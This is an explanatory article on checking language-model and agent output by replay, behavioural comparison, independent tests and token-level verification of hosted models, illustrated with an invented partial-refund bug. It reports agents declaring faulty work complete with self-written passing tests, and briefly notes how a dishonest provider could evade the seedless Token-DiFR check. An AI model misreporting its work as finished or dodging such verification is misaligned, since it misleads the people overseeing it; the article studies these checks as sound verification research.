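# Second checks on language-model output by replay, comparison and judge models

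## What is a second check, and why not simply ask the model again?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs and send requests to other systems. Both make mistakes, and both often present wrong work as finished. A second check is any check of that work, after the model has handed it over, by a process that did not produce it. It can replay recorded work or a proposed change, which means running it again in a sandbox, an isolated environment where actions cannot affect real systems. It can compare the resulting behaviour with a reference, such as an older version of the same program. It can also use a judge model, another language model that reads the work and returns a verdict or a score. The model or agent being checked is called the generator.

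An invented example shows what such a check is for. A shop's software can refund orders, but only in full. An agent receives the request: "Allow partial refunds. Never refund more than the customer paid." It rewrites the refund function so that a clerk can enter an amount. If the amount is no more than the price of the order, the function sends a refund request to the payment provider. The agent then writes three tests for an order of 100 euros: refunds of 100 and 30 should go through, and a refund of 120 should fail. All three tests pass, and the agent reports the task as complete. However, the function never subtracts earlier refunds, so a customer who paid 100 euros can get 60 back on Monday and another 60 on Tuesday.

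### Why the same request yields different texts

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling step picks one token, appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text. The simplest rule, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Most models instead draw at random, after a setting called the temperature has reshaped the probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z_i* and the temperature is *τ*, its probability is

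p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5.

Small chances of picking a less probable token add up over a long text. If the most probable token had a 99% chance at every step, a 200-token function would consist entirely of most probable tokens only about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). A single departure can change everything after it, because each token depends on the ones before. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), two small models at a temperature of 0.7 gave a new answer on almost every repeat of a prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that some variation remains even at a temperature of zero.

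Programs with different text can be equally correct. One run of the refund request might produce a program that keeps a running total of what the customer has received, while another produces one that adds up the entries in a refund table. The two programs share few lines but behave identically. Conversely, a correct function that checks the amount against "price minus earlier refunds" differs from the faulty one by only a few words. A word-for-word comparison would therefore flag the two correct programs as different and rate the correct and faulty functions as nearly the same. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that fifty runs of one prompt on Claude Haiku 4.5 gave six distinct files, which differed in variable names, whitespace and the wording of comments. The property the experiment measured, whether the file contained a certain test class, did not vary.

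A comparison should usually cover what the output does. For a function, that means the results it returns for the same inputs. For an agent that edits documents, it means the state of the changed file, and for an agent that acts on other systems, it means the requests it sends. A diff is the set of differences between two texts, states or behaviours. For code that handles payments, a diff of the amounts sent to the payment provider is far more informative than a diff of the lines of code.

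Asking the model again gives a second sample from the same source. If the two answers behave differently, at least one is probably wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. If they behave alike, both may contain the same mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran ten models eight times each on 280 chains of twenty consecutive programming requests, and graded the final code with tests that the agents never saw. On average, 51% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 71% of the chains. The model failed every time on the other 29%. So on at least about a fifth of the chains, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same inconsistency in earlier work, particularly on complex problems. Asking again can therefore produce a correct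 answer, but a separate check is needed to identify it.

### What the generator's own checks are worth

A generation-time check is one the generator makes on its own work, in the same session, before handing it over. Coding agents do this routinely. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents had run tests before about 99% of submissions in a sample of 600.

Such checks can improve the work. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests first, then revise both code and tests for up to ten rounds. With GPT-5-mini, the agent completed 78% of 455 functions from real repositories, compared with 61% for a general-purpose coding agent. The tests also improved when measured against the known correct code.

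A pass at the end of the session is much weaker evidence. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to build 73 software features in successive stages, and ran hidden tests after each stage. The agents' own final tests passed in 73.8% of the stages. Of those stages, only 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, hardly more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. Similarly, in Cuadron and Gupta's sample, the last test run had passed before 78% of the wrong submissions and 73% of the right ones.

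Part of the explanation is that each token a model writes depends on the text so far, and by the time an agent writes its tests, that text includes its own code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) isolated this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs from five models and asked the same models for tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty program or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. Tests from the fresh conversation exposed the fault in 25% of cases, compared with about 14% for tests from the conversation containing the faulty program. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they exercised explained the gap, so the likely cause is the expected results written into the tests. Instructing the models to reason step by step did not remove the gap.

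The refund function could fail this way. Suppose the agent reads "never refund more than the customer paid" as a limit on each single refund. If it tests two refunds at all, its test will expect both 60-euro refunds to succeed, and the test will pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general case. The agent derives both the program and the tests from its interpretation of the specification. When that interpretation is wrong, the program and tests agree with each other but not with the specification. *FeatureArc* reports 239 stages in which the agent's tests touched every stated criterion and passed, the hidden tests failed, and no earlier failed stage was the cause. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of them.

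An agent can also understand the task fully but test too little of it. This was the only weakness that Sion and April observed in their own experiment. The agent's programs were correct, but its tests missed some subtle interactions, so a later change could have broken these unnoticed. Other tests run the right code but check nothing that matters. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a task in which the evaluators replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with a line that returns zero. A program deliberately altered like this is called a mutant, and a good test suite should fail on it. GPT-5.4's test passed because it used a case in which doing nothing gives the expected result. In an engineering calculation reported in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the agent allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to compute, so an answer of zero would have passed.

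### The oracle problem and the four possible verdicts

Every test needs an input and an oracle, the means of deciding whether the result is right. The oracle may be an expected value, a written specification, an older program or a person. A computer can try thousands of refund amounts in a second, but checking the results requires knowing what each amount should produce. The oracle problem is that a reliable source for this is often missing or expensive.

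Some testing tools record what the program does now and treat that as correct. This method can reveal later changes but not existing faults. Language models can propose expected results from a description, but according to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), their tests also tend to capture what the code does instead of what it should do. Small models are also unreliable at predicting the correct output. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two models with seven and nine billion parameters proposed expected outputs for programming problems, using only inputs on which all the accepted solutions agreed. The proposals were right between 28% and 59% of the time, depending on the model and the set of problems.

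Since the oracle can be wrong or incomplete, a check has four possible outcomes.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The check passes it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance: the faulty refund function goes live |
| **The check fails it** | False rejection: a sound refund function fails over the wording of an error message | Correct rejection |

False acceptance usually comes from something the oracle does not cover. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a patch to code that sorts records. The patch broke sorting by an explicitly chosen order but passed the designated tests, which used only the default order. The paper's example of false rejection is a task to show type information in diagrams. The tests imported a helper function by a name that the task description did not give, so a solution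 that did everything requested could fail.

False rejections add up quickly when one failing test is enough to block a change. In Sion and April's experiment, at most 2.3% of the tests written by independent verifiers contradicted the correct reference program. Yet the most thorough verifier blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases, even after the researchers fixed a defect in the program that runs the tests.

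The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass a check, but a person looking at a pass wants to know what share of the passed outputs is wrong, which also depends on how often the generator errs. In *FeatureArc*, 47% of the stages that ended with passing self-tests failed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. Wang and colleagues' totals also imply that about 70% of the wrong stages had passing self-tests, compared with 77% of the right ones. A check that passes wrong and right work at such similar rates provides little information, even when it is run repeatedly.

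### Four ways for a check to be independent

A second check adds information to the extent that it can reject output that the generator's own check would have passed. The two checks can differ in context, model, evidence and source of truth.

A checker with a fresh context does not see the generator's conversation. The lecture slides of UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* describe an agent that repairs a cache leaking data between customers, adds a test and declares the fix correct. Its earlier diagnosis biases the re-check, so the slides recommend giving a reviewer only the change and the current code. Sion and April tested a fresh context by planting 46 errors to see which tests would catch them. The generator's own tests caught 85% on average, and a verifier running the same model in a new session caught 95%. The gain was less clear when models reviewed work by reading it. Song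 (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, but a single review there scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to show a difference.

A different model has different training and perhaps different blind spots, although models from separate companies can still make the same mistakes. A checker that uses the generator's model but doesn't see its conversation has a separate context but the same training. A different model loses that separation of context if it first reads the generator's explanation of why the fix works, so only its training is independent.

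A second check that uses different evidence usually runs the code instead of reading it. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's assessment of a scenario and the result of running the corresponding test as separate kinds of evidence. For example, a reviewer may read the line "refund if the amount is not above the price" and find it sensible. But running two 60-euro refunds for the same purchase in a sandbox produces two payment requests totalling 120 euros, which may be more than the price. Execution covers only the inputs that someone tries, though, and a reader may notice without any test that the code doesn't subtract earlier refunds.

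A different source of truth changes the oracle, and without it the other changes may achieve nothing. For example, if a separate process reruns the agent's three refund tests in a clean sandbox, all three will pass again. Liang and colleagues suggest recording who proposes the input, who determines the expected output and what validates that expectation, none of which is clear from the label "generated test".

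Sion and April add two organisational conditions: the generator's control loop should not start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's objective should not depend on the generator's success.

Each check can therefore answer only certain questions. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) makes a similar list for software projects, in which compiling is the bare minimum and unit tests cover only the paths they explicitly exercise. For the refund function the possibilities look like this:

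| Check | Question it can answer | Result for the refund function |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's tests again | Does the code still meet the agent's own expectations? | Passes |
| Compare with the old version | What has changed for cases the old version handled? | Full refunds behave as before; no reference exists for partial ones |
| Run tests written from the request in a fresh session | Does the code fit a second reading of the request? | Fails, if a test makes two refunds on one order |
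| Have a judge model read the change | Does the code look right to another reader? | Depends on whether the reader notices the missing subtraction |
| Ask the person who made the request | Is this what the shop wanted? | Settles what the limit means |

The last row covers the gap between a written specification and what people actually want, which Sion and April do not expect verification to close. If the customer also paid five euros for shipping, the request does not specify whether the limit is 100 euros or 105, so the shop has to decide.

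## How can an agent's run be replayed if it never repeats itself?

Rerunning a task is the most direct second check, but an agent rarely takes the same steps twice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of 500 real software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single try. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% all five times. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time, and the verdict varied on the other 16.

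Failures are hard to reproduce too. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed attempts at web tasks by multi-agent systems and reran each one three times. The same failure came back in 68% of the reruns, but only 41% of the attempts failed the same way all three times. So if a developer changes something and the next run succeeds, the change may not be the reason.

Executing an agent's finished work again gives much more consistent results than running the agent again. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 identically set up runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. On their accuracy scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores within a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When they ran a delivered program again from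 scratch, its score changed by no more than about 0.0002. There are therefore two practical ways to replay an agent's work. One is to record the parts of the run that vary and feed them back during the replay. The other is to execute only the finished work again.

### Recording a run and serving it back

Much of an agent system is ordinary code that passes messages, reads the model's replies and calls tools. This code normally does the same thing when given the same inputs, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording every input that can vary, including the model's replies. A model that runs locally, handles one request at a time and starts from a fixed random seed can repeat its output exactly, but a model hosted by a provider is not guaranteed to.

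*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool built on this idea. Developers use one line of code to mark each point where a run can diverge, called a boundary. A boundary can be a model call, a tool call or a routing decision, in which the program chooses the next step. Each time a run crosses a boundary, the tool stores the input, the output and details such as the model version. On replay, the program's ordinary code runs again, but at each boundary the program receives the stored output, so it doesn't call the model.

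Replay also needs a rule for choosing which stored output to return. Chronicle matches calls by name and count, so the third call to the model receives the third stored reply. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole request and returns a stored reply only if the hash matches. Luan and colleagues check both the position and the content of each request, and stop the replay at the first mismatch. Matching by count still works when a prompt is harmlessly reworded, but it can also return a reply that was recorded for a different question.

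Suppose the shop from the earlier example has a support agent that uses the faulty refund function. A customer who paid 100 euros and got 60 back on Monday writes again on Tuesday, and the agent refunds another 60. The recording has three steps, which the two kinds of replay treat differently.

| Step | Output recorded on Tuesday | Full replay | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model call | Refund 60 euros on this order | From the record | From the record |
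| Refund function | 60 euros refunded | From the record | Runs live with the new code |
| Second model call | A message telling the customer that the money is on its way | From the record | Runs live |

In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. This tests the fixed code between the boundaries. For example, it would show whether a new version still reads the amount correctly from the model's reply. But the refund function never runs, so the replay returns "60 euros refunded" whether or not a developer has corrected that function.

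In cut-point replay, the developer chooses which steps run live. Here the corrected function receives the same order and amount as on Tuesday, subtracts Monday's refund and refuses to pay, so the test passes. Because a live refund function sends real payment requests, this step has to run in a sandbox with a stand-in for the payment provider.

The sandbox must also contain Monday's refund. Chronicle stores the refund function's inputs and outputs, but not the database rows it reads. If the sandbox starts with an empty database, even a correct function will find no earlier refund and pay out. The test would then produce a false rejection by failing a sound fix.

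### What the cut-point tests caught

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded incidents. In one, an agent used the order number as the refund amount, and the fix was to cap each refund at a set amount. A cap of 100 euros would stop that mistake but still allow two refunds of 60 euros. In another, a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares became a sale of 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The other four involved a wrong currency, an email sent to too many people, a substituted bank account and a deleted production file.

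The cut-point tests covered three versions of the tool in each of the six incidents: the faulty tool, the corrected tool and a harmless variation of the corrected one. They gave the right verdict every time. A baseline that replaced every step with its recorded output marked all three versions as failing in every incident, because it always returned the unsafe result from the recording.

They then checked whether the tests would detect a damaged fix. They created 192 mutants of the corrected tools by altering a comparison, a logical operator or a constant. A test caught a mutant if it gave a different verdict on the mutant than on the intact fix. The cut-point tests caught 51 mutants. The baseline caught none because, by design, it never runs the mutated code.

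No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 surviving mutants, because they behaved the same as the corrected tool on the recorded input. For example, if the corrected tool refuses refunds above 100 euros and the recorded request was for 48,213 euros, a mutant that refuses refunds of 100 euros or more also refuses that request. Only a request for exactly 100 euros would reveal the change, and the recording does not contain one. Other mutants altered lines that the recorded input never reached. The remaining 31 survivors changed details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. The tests caught 51 of the 82 mutants (62%) that changed any behaviour on the recorded input, and none of the survivors let the recorded unsafe action through.

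These results show that the mechanism works, but they do not give a detection rate for real systems. Fixed programs replaced the models, so the exact agreement of 20 replays shows only that storing and serving outputs works. The authors wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, and every incident had just three steps, with no loops or retries. Each recording also tests only one input, though a developer can partly make up for this by varying that input by hand. For instance, after Monday's refund of 60 euros, a request for 40 should succeed and one for 40.01 should fail.

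### How long a recording stays valid after a change

A recorded answer applies only to the situation that produced it. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon the situation changes when a different model takes over partway through a run. Two small models worked on software problems, and at a chosen step either the same model or the other one continued from an identical starting point. After an early switch to the other model, the next action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6–35% when the same model continued. Only 3–8% of the recorded states after an early switch still matched what happened, versus 34–39% after a late switch.

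Recorded answers are therefore safest before the changed step, and everything after it should run live. Luan and colleagues' system, which works this way, raised the share of attempts that reproduced the original failure from 68% to 81%. The share of cases in which all three attempts reproduced it rose from 41% to 52%. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from the later steps, which still ran live.

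The same method helps to tell whether a repair worked or the rerun was just lucky. When Luan and colleagues restarted the whole task, with or without feedback on the failed attempt, they fixed at most 6.9% of the failures in up to three attempts. When they replayed the run up to a suspicious step and intervened there once, they fixed 20.2%. The intervention also used evidence about what had gone wrong at that step, so replay alone does not explain the difference.

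Other systems do the opposite, running the model live while the tools return their recorded outputs. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the system runs a new model this way and compares its conclusion with the old one. This uses few resources and is safe, because no tool acts on a real system. However, Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks different questions. If the new model looks up a customer whom the old one never checked, the recording contains no response to return. A cautious rule would be to stop the replay there and mark the result as unknown.

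### Replaying a finished change from a clean state

A code change can be checked without any recording of the run. A second process runs the files the agent handed over in an empty sandbox. *MINDFORGE* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this check when turning open-source programs into training tasks for other models. An agent first works out how to compile a program, then writes the steps into a build script and adds a few sample commands that exercise the program.

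The host, an ordinary program that the agent cannot modify, then fetches the same source code into a new sandbox and runs the script. It tries the sample commands on both the rebuilt program and the agent's build. The normal output, error messages and exit codes, which indicate success or failure, must all match. If any differ, the agent has to try again. The two builds need not be identical byte for byte, since a compiler may write a timestamp or a folder name into a file without changing what the program does.

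Replay runs only the steps in the script, so the new sandbox lacks anything the agent installed or set up by hand, and a build that depends on it fails. The refund function could fail this way even if its logic is correct. Suppose the agent keeps a running total of refunds in a new database column, which it created by typing a command during its session. Its tests pass in that session because the column exists. In a clean sandbox, the first refund stops with an error, as it would on the shop's live system. Clean replay can also expose forgotten packages, system settings and generated files.

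But files alone may not be enough to restore the work. In an experiment in *Returning to Development States* (2026), new agents took over a half-finished task that involved a warehouse database. All five agents that received only a diff of the files failed, as did all five that started from scratch. Four of the five that received a snapshot of the whole machine, including the database, succeeded.

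A checker should choose which of these to restore based on what will go live. If the database changes will be delivered too, a check that restores only the files will reject complete work. But a full snapshot will hide missing pieces if only the files will reach the live system.

Another way to rebuild a state is to repeat every command the agent ran. Gonuguntla did this in fresh sandboxes, and 99.99% of 11,702 commands gave the same exit code as before. This is strong evidence that the commands succeeded or failed as they had the first time, but a command can succeed both times and still write different files.

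### State that a recording leaves out

Chronicle's replay is faithful only if each boundary's output depends solely on its stored input. A function that reads a clock or a database breaks this condition. A random call that nobody marked as a boundary runs live and is not checked. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict mode that compares every event in the replay with the recorded one. A step that reads the current time fails in this mode, with an error that identifies the first event that differs, but passes in the more permissive mode.

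In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and executed the recorded code again without calling a model. With the documented settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed text, the database changes and the test verdict. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 runs reproduced all three.

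Most of that difference was superficial. In 25 runs, the first mismatch was the text of a login token, which contains an expiry time. When the remaining code was allowed to run, 24 of these runs ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original, and the other did not finish within the time limit. In four other runs, the printed text and verdicts matched the originals, but some database rows did not.

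A replay can match on all three counts and still differ in a way that matters later. Liu and Lu produced two such replays of one run, then added commands that logged out of the current session and tried to reuse the first login token. In one replay, all the logins had produced the same token, so logging out cancelled it and the app refused the request. In the other, the 20 logins had produced different tokens, and the app accepted the request and created a playlist.

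The checking software can also interfere with the comparison. AppWorld's evaluator changed which database a later export read from, so comparing the states after the evaluation instead of before it would have reduced the matches from 68 to 58. Saving a copy of the state before the evaluator runs avoids the problem.

Restoring a snapshot several times is not a complete safeguard either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restored each saved state five times and compared fingerprints of the copies. All 144 checks passed, and the method detected all 45 changes the researchers made on purpose. But it cannot detect anything the snapshot left out, because all five copies lack it.

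Steps can also change order. Chronicle raises an error if a replay crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original run did, but not if the same steps occur in a different order. It would not flag a refund system that paid before looking up earlier refunds, even if the original run looked them up first. Some changes in order are harmless, such as swapping two independent lookups. One of Khatchadourian's agents reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of its cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a faulty record, but only the first also called the tool for alerting a person.

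Network services and the machine itself also add variation. A replay that calls a live currency service depends on today's exchange rates as well as the code. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic engineers ran one model on the same tasks under different memory limits. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. The overall success rate differed by six percentage points, partly because extra memory let the agent use tools that need more of it. Correct work may therefore fail on replay if the sandbox has less memory than the original.

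### Tests that pass or fail by chance

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code under the same conditions. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend the tests of four database systems, then ran the new tests 30 times. They found 115 flaky tests. The share of passing generated tests that were flaky ranged from almost zero to 0.71%, depending on the system and the model.

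In 72 of the 115, the test expected results in an order that the database does not guarantee. A refund test would have this fault if it expected Monday's refund before Tuesday's without asking the database to sort them. Another 12 left behind changes that affected the next run. For example, a test might refund an order in full and never reset it, so there is nothing left to refund on the second run. Using a fresh sandbox for every run solves the second problem but not the first.

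If a test suite contains five flaky tests, each fails independently in 10% of runs, and a single failure blocks a change, the suite rejects a correct change 41% of the time. Teams often respond by rerunning failed tests, but this can let faulty code pass. Suppose the refund function pays twice only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, and a test triggers this on half of its runs. A rule that accepts any pass within three attempts would accept the faulty function 87.5% of the time.

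Repetition also misses rare failures. Berndt and colleagues calculate that thirty runs have a 99% chance of exposing a test that fails 15% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the chance is only 26% for a test that fails 1% of the time. Models can also copy flaky checks into new tests. When the researchers added a check that failed at random to the existing tests, the models copied it into about two thirds of the new tests for one database system and half of those for another. Berndt and colleagues therefore advise developers to repair flaky tests before asking a model to write more.

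## Can the text generation itself be re-run and compared?

The replays described so far mostly took the model's replies from a record. A check can also run the model again on the same request and compare the texts. This could show whether the stated model wrote the text and whether the server ran it correctly. Many customers can't see either for themselves, because the model runs on another company's servers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model name on such a service is only a claim. The provider can save money by using a smaller or less precise model, and its servers can have bugs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the server from choosing the most probable tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

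Comparing a re-run with the original output is not easy because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, where it takes the most probable token at every step.

### Why answers vary at a temperature of zero

Computers store the numbers in a language model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model computes its token scores from many such sums. Adding in a different order changes the scores slightly, which can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks.

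The same request can get different answers because the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Each of the GPU's many cores can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. Customers cannot control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are using the server. Another common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines rejects this because repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results.

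To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which Feynman's birthplace appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight.

### Servers that repeat their output exactly

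A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, one kernel always divides 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 without them.

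Two open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable text generation. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers have tested it on a list of open models. In both programs, the operator has to switch the feature on. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, customers can also send a seed with each request. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers, so the same request and seed give the same answer even above a temperature of zero.

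The main drawback of deterministic inference is speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the feature mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing an exact repeat forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut tokens generated per second by 56% in one test. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps most of the faster kernels and pads every batch to a fixed shape. This works because most of those kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape.

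Even batch-invariant kernels may give different results on another type of GPU or with another software version. A customer who reruns a request on different equipment therefore needs a comparison that tolerates small numerical differences.

### Comparing tokens under the same random noise

Karvonen and colleagues developed such a comparison, called Token-DiFR. A verifier uses a trusted copy of the model to check text that a provider has generated. It also needs the prompt, the sampling settings and the seed.

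The method samples tokens with the Gumbel-Max trick. Suppose again that token *i* has the score *z_i* and the temperature is *τ*. The server draws a random number *g_i* for every token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, then picks the token with the highest total, *z_i* + *τg_i*. This gives each token the same probability of being picked as the usual sampling formula does. If the provider and verifier use the same seed, they draw the same random numbers, so any disagreement between their picks must come from their scores or settings.

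The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished text into the model and computes the scores at every position in a single pass, rather than generating a new text. Karvonen and colleagues note that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. The verifier always continues from the provider's tokens, so one harmless difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

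At each position, the verifier measures how far the provider's token *c* falls short of the token that the verifier would have picked:

δ = max_i (z_i + τ g_i) − (z_c + τ g_c)

If the two tokens are the same, the gap *δ* is zero. Suppose the shop's support agent has written "Your refund is", and the verifier computes these values for three possible next tokens at a temperature of 1:

| Next token | Score | Noise | Total | Gap if the provider returned it |
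|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| complete | 4.40 | 0.88 | 5.28 | 0.02 |
| pending | 3.10 | −0.40 | 2.70 | 2.60 |

The verifier would have picked "approved". If the provider returned "complete", a tiny rounding difference could explain it, because the two words' totals are almost tied. If it returned "pending", rounding is an unlikely explanation, and the provider may have used a different seed, settings or model.

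A single large gap is still weak evidence. For example, a verifier might look for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Among tokens that passed the verifier's sampling filters, gaps above 2.6 occurred less than once in 10,000 tokens when Llama 3.1 8B ran as specified, and about once in 1,000 with 4-bit weights. The verifier therefore averages the gaps over many tokens, first capping extreme values so that a few don't dominate. If the provider returned a token that the filters would have excluded, the gap is infinite and the verifier sets it to the cap.

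To choose a threshold, the verifier generates text with the correct model and settings on trusted machines. The average gaps in these runs show how much variation is normal. The verifier then flags a provider whose average gap is higher than almost all of these.

### How well Token-DiFR detects a different set-up

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, two with about eight billion parameters and one with about 30 billion. In most honest runs, over 98% of the tokens matched the verifier's choice, and the lowest rate was 95%. With 4-bit weights, 92–93% matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% did, because one token is almost certain at many positions. Counting matches therefore ignores the information in the size of the gaps.

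They measured detection with AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the faulty set-up scores higher than one from an honest run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights was 0.978 with 100 tokens and 0.9993 with 300. Those figures cover all thresholds, including ones that would cause many false alarms. For thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the AUC was 0.79 with 100 tokens and 0.98 with 300, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.

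Smaller changes take more text to detect. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to tell that the model's working memory of earlier tokens was stored in 8 bits. A 200-token refund function is too short, so the verifier would have to combine it with other output from the same provider, and the result would apply to the whole batch.

Detection can also get harder when the honest runs come from different equipment. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a verifier using the same set-up as the provider could detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens. When the honest runs came from two types of GPU, the normal range was wider and the standard score no longer reliably detected this change. Using different equipment made almost no difference to detection for the two smaller models.

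Running the same model with Hugging Face's software instead widened the range further and made the 8-bit working memory hard to detect too. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main results for that model. They argue that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. A verifier who accepts them will miss more real changes, and one who doesn't will flag some providers that use the right weights. 4-bit weights and wrong seeds remained easy to detect either way.

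Averaging can also hide rare faults. One simulated bug chose at random between the model's two highest-scoring options for 1% of tokens. The average gap missed this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs covered both types of GPU. A score that counted only the most extreme gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

### When the provider sends more, or no seed is available

Token-DiFR uses only the text, but a model's internal numbers, called activations, contain more information. In Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix that it shares with the verifier. This compresses thousands of values into a few, called a fingerprint, while roughly preserving the distance between one set of activations and another. The verifier computes its own fingerprint for the same text and measures the difference between the two fingerprints. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method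 detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens.

Activation-DiFR needs no shared sampling seed, but the provider has to modify its server and send the fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it, because a provider could generate the text another way, run it through the correct model and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods for critical applications.

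Customers can already use Token-DiFR on open models without a seed by requesting answers at temperature zero, where sampling involves no random noise. In November 2025, the researchers checked five services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way. Two gave results consistent with the precision they advertised, and three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

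### Tests that compare samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers from a service with many answers from a reference copy of the model. Their test needs neither a seed nor the model's scores. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character, then compares the averages:

D = (average within service A) + (average within service B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

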